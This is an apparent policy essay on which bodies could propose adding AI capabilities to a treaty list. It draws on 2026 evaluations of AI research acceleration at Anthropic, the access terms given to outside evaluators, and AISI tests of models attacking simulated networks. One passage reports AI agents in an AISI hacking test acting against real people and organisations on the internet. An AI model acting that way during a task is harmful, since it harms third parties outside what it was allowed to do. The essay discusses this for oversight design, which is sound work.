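Any government could study ketamine without asking its manufacturers for permission. An unreleased AI model is much harder to study, because the developer keeps it on its own computers and decides who may test it. The right to propose an AI capability could therefore be much more useful to a holder with access to the model than to one without it.

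| Possible proposer | What it can observe | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Unreleased models, all its test results, and how its own staff use the models | During training and before release |
| Government institute | A model with its safeguards off, if the developer cooperates | In one 2026 case, days before release |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever its agreement with the developer covers | Before release, or during a periodic review |
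| Treaty staff (hypothetical) | Reports from governments, and inspections if the treaty allows them | After a government reports |
| State without a frontier developer | Public models, published tests, and harm on its own territory | After release |

### What outsiders miss

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The team saw test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building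 AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and said a speed-up nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current speed-up.

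Someone who studied only public models could easily have missed the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks that reading is untenable once recent internal models are included, which raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the earlier one to about 1.9 times. He also notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. If full-time specialists were surprised, a foreign ministry is unlikely to have known that there was anything to propose.

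### Whether Anthropic disclosed what it knew

Anthropic had already covered the subject in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described a large speed-up from AI but put it below the doubling that would cross the company's own threshold. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

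METR read both versions and calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that the acceleration was 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

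The public report therefore understated the acceleration, but I wouldn't call this concealment, since Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish the criticism. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Still, the wording was convenient for Anthropic. METR (2026) had already judged in May that the earlier risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

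At the start of November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

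If a treaty required developers to report only when they were confident they had crossed a threshold, a company in Anthropic's position could have waited from August to November without breaking the rule. If the treaty also required them to report plausible crossings, the company would have had to report in August.

Redaction would also make a proposal hard to support. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could have told governments that progress had roughly doubled, but they would have had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

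### The terms on which developers admit outsiders

METR's agreements with developers varied widely during 2026, even with the same company. The table also includes OpenAI's newer arrangement with several assessors.

| Arrangement | Access | Developer's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Their most capable internal models and other private information | Could leave silently before approving any disclosures; could redact private information; could not veto the final report |
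| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September | Remote access to the model over 10 business days | Could review and edit METR's summary |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything that was not already public |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced in October | Employee-like access for six people | Cannot veto the findings; can require some redactions |
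| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced in November | A scope agreed with each assessor | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

The September arrangement gave Anthropic the most say over the wording. METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. A month later, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced much deeper access for METR and said Anthropic wanted to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding and its own. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

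OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In November, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors publish independently, subject to the redactions and delays listed in the table.

These terms are reasonable for an evaluator that writes reports, but would be poor for one that files treaty proposals. Redactions could remove evidence a proposal needs, and a delay could make the proposal miss a meeting. Developers also control whether an evaluation happens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers may engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. A treaty could not rely on developers to arrange evaluations when they would prefer not to know the results, or not to share them.

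### What each proposer stands to gain or lose

A developer has a reason to keep quiet about a capability that could bring controls on its product. It may also have a reason to exaggerate, because a warning about its own model can advertise it. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, and that some pointed to a rival model, GPT-5.5, which performed about as well on a range of hacking tests.

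A developer could go further and propose only capabilities in which a rival was ahead. For example, a company that had not yet automated much of its own research could ask for limits on automated AI research. The limits might still be justified, so governments shouldn't reject the proposal just because the company would benefit, but they would need to know that it would.

Governments have mixed motives too. A state that hosts a leading developer may try to protect it by opposing a listing, much as Canada opposed the listing of chrysotile asbestos in 2011. It may also try to write an entry that mainly covers another country's models, or want the capability for itself. The head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency signed a public warning about AI hacking in June 2026, but the agency also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence. Such an agency may understand the models'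 capabilities well and still oppose international limits on them.

States without frontier developers would lose less from a listing and might gain protection from attacks, so they are the governments most likely to propose one. They too could act out of self-interest, using a proposal to bargain for money or access to models. But a proposal from one of them would be harder to dismiss as an attempt to help its own companies.

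Independent evaluators may depend on the companies they assess. METR explains in the introduction to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with developers, and that this affected the pilot. For this reason, METR offered participants the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

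METR stood by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises is a good sign. But one company usually reaches a capability before the others, so a proposal to list that capability would often prompt the comparison METR avoided.

Concern about industry influence predates these arrangements. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of how industry bends regulation to its own interests, known as regulatory capture, in the United States. Experts identified agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and the management of information in 9. The study recorded experts' opinions and did not measure influence directly. METR's account describes first-hand how one evaluator's dependence affected its decisions.

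Government institutes have less commercial reason to please developers, but they may also need their cooperation to test unreleased models. There is some evidence that one of them will publish embarrassing findings. On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. It published its *Incident Report* a week later. AISI was quick to admit its own mistake, but we can't infer from this whether the British government would file a proposal against an ally's leading company.

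### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's tests of hacking ability allow a more concrete comparison of the five positions. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder, a newer version of Mythos later completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, which the first version had failed to complete.

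On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

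| Model | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer model therefore needed about 64% less time and 61% less money.

The test had limits that would matter in a dispute over a listing. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. One important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. However, the models might have done better with better tools, a larger budget or human guidance.

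The wording of a proposal would determine whether this evidence supports it. In April, there would have been good evidence for an entry covering systems that can break into "weakly defended" networks unaided. By December, there would also have been good evidence for an entry covering "hardened" networks, but still not for one covering "actively defended" networks.

### Who could have filed, and when

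The dates below are inferences based on the assumptions that an AI treaty was already in force and that each body could file as soon as it had usable evidence.

| Who may propose | Weakly defended networks | Hardened networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One government | April: the UK, on AISI's test | 7 August: any government, on OpenAI's public warning about Astra. By 13 November: the UK, on AISI's test |
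| Several governments together | 22 June: five allies that issued a joint warning | December: the UK and partners, on AISI's report |
| Expert panel | April or May, on AISI's published results | August, as a precaution; December, on AISI's report |
| Secretariat | April, on AISI's published results | August, as a precaution; December, on AISI's report |
| Developer | By 7 April: Anthropic, when it announced Mythos Preview | 6 August: OpenAI, after its internal tests |

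Britain would have had the evidence but might have declined to file a proposal. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its launch, and a proposal that led to controls on the model could have put that early access at risk. The United States might also have declined, to protect OpenAI and Anthropic. But if any party could propose, neither government could have prevented another from filing. AISI had published its April results, so a country with no laboratory could have attached them to its own proposal. With Novichoks, by contrast, the governments with the best information kept it secret.

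Several governments could have acted together by 22 June, when the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk and that the timeline was "not years, it is months" (Yildirim (2026), *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*). The five governments might still have refused to sponsor a listing, since it is much easier for a government to warn companies than to restrict them. China could also have objected that all five were close allies. A rule like the Rotterdam Convention's main route would have been even harder to satisfy, because a joint warning would not count as the legal restriction it requires.

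An expert panel could have filed a proposal based on AISI's April report without waiting for any government. But a panel that required consensus might have hesitated, since AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. A panel that met once a year might not have met until the autumn. The secretariat could have acted on the same published evidence within days, though one that relied on the United States for much of its budget might have preferred to wait for a government to file first.

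OpenAI had the earliest evidence on hardened networks, and it made its concern public a day after forming it. A right to propose would therefore have let it act only a day before everyone else. The company also launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a model it rated "critical" for hacking, so its willingness to warn the public is weak evidence that it would have asked governments for binding limits.

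In the hacking case, warnings and test results were published, so almost anyone with the right to propose an addition could have done so. The most useful evidence of the acceleration at Anthropic stayed private, so giving more bodies the right to propose would have helped much less than giving one of them access to that evidence and permission to share it with governments in confidence.

### Eight months on a treaty's timetable

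AISI's report on 1 December came 238 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. The table applies the normal timetables of two treaties, about 360 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention if there is no objection and about 90 days under the anti-doping convention.

| Date of filing | In force after 360 days | In force after 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April 2026 | 2 April 2027 | 6 July 2026 |
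| 7 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 5 November 2026 |
| 13 November 2026 | 8 November 2027 | 11 February 2027 |
| 1 December 2026 | 26 November 2027 | 1 March 2027 |

On the slower timetable, even an April filing would have taken effect four months after AISI's December report. On the faster one, a filing on 7 August would have taken effect shortly before GPT-6.2 Astra's release. Other treaties would have been no faster than the slower timetable. The Stockholm Convention's delay after a decision is a year by itself, and a drug notification filed in April would normally have waited until the following March for a vote.

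Filing on 7 August instead of 13 November would have saved 98 days, while using the faster timetable instead of the slower one would have saved 270. Drafters of an AI treaty would therefore gain more from setting short deadlines than from finding the earliest possible proposer, provided somebody files.

Short deadlines would also make testing harder. A treaty entry needs a test, and the Zero Energy test took five months to build before the first models beat it. An entry that named one particular test could be out of date almost as soon as governments adopted it. It would be safer for the entry to describe the ability and let evaluators replace the test as models improve.

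### Combining the powers

The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already combines petitions, proposals by a Director-General and decisions by governments, but it applies them to technical definitions and research restrictions, not to capabilities. The designs below are inferences from the older treaties and the events of 2026, and no source proposes them in this form.

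One design would let anyone petition an expert panel, which could then file a proposal for governments to decide. Governments could also file directly, so the panel could not block them. The process might run as follows:

1. On day 0, a developer, evaluator, charity or member of the public submits a draft entry and supporting evidence.
2. By day 21, the panel files a proposal or publishes its reasons for refusing.
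3. By day 60, a separate group of evaluators reports on the evidence.
4. By day 90, governments vote.
5. On day 120, the listing takes effect.

If every body had met its deadline and governments had approved the entry, a petition about weakly defended networks filed on 7 April 2026 would have led to a listing by 5 August, two days before OpenAI's warning about Astra. Governments might well have refused to approve it. The timetable would leave little time to consult countries with small administrations, so treaty staff would need to help them.

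Another design would require both a finding by the panel and one government as sponsor, in exchange for a faster vote. The government would take political responsibility, and the panel would provide some protection against proposals meant only to hurt a rival. This would have suited the hacking case, where the evidence was public and many governments could have sponsored an entry. But a treaty with only two or three members might have no willing sponsor.

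A third design, for evidence that stays inside a company, would start with a duty to report instead of a petition. A developer would have to tell the panel in confidence when it thought a model had plausibly crossed a threshold. The panel would then have to file a proposal or explain to governments why it had not. Anthropic's private estimate in August would probably have been enough to start this process. A dishonest developer could still stay silent, so the treaty would need inspections or protected channels for employees to report.

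### Safeguards against bad proposals and quiet refusals

All three designs would need a standard form for evidence. Judging by AISI's caveats, the form should cover how many times the model tried and succeeded, what access and tools it had at the start, whether its safeguards were on, what defences it faced, how much the runs cost, and whether a person helped. A proposer might not have all of this information, and a country reporting an attack almost certainly would not. The form should therefore let proposers mark information as unavailable, and the panel should decide whether the rest is enough.

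Proposers and evaluators should also disclose their interests, including payments and shares. Evaluators should disclose any agreement for access to future models, which could matter more than either. METR would also need to disclose the free use of Anthropic's models it received, even though it used them mostly for data analysis. A developer would have to say whether the proposed entry would affect its own models, its competitors' or both.

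Some evidence will have to stay secret because it could help attackers or rival developers. The developer should not make the final decision on what to withhold, since it may be the subject of the proposal. Officials bound by confidentiality could make that decision, let the evaluators and governments see the full evidence, and publish a list of what they withhold, much as METR did in November. Developers should not have the option to withdraw silently that METR offered in its pilot. If a developer stops cooperating, the panel should say so publicly and be free to file a proposal based on the evidence it already has.

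Missed deadlines need a consequence, or a panel could avoid a difficult case by never answering. If the panel missed its deadline on a petition that met the evidence requirements, the petition could go to governments automatically. That might encourage people to file too many petitions, so the treaty could limit automatic referral to petitions from accredited evaluators and let the panel group similar ones.

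Published reasons would be useful at every stage where someone can refuse a proposal. The panel would have to say whether it thought the evidence weak, the wording unclear or the danger too small, so the petitioner could fix the problem or take the case to a government. Governments that voted against a proposal the panel had supported should give reasons too. They could keep intelligence out of the public version, but they would have to say whether they disputed the danger or accepted it and objected to the cost.
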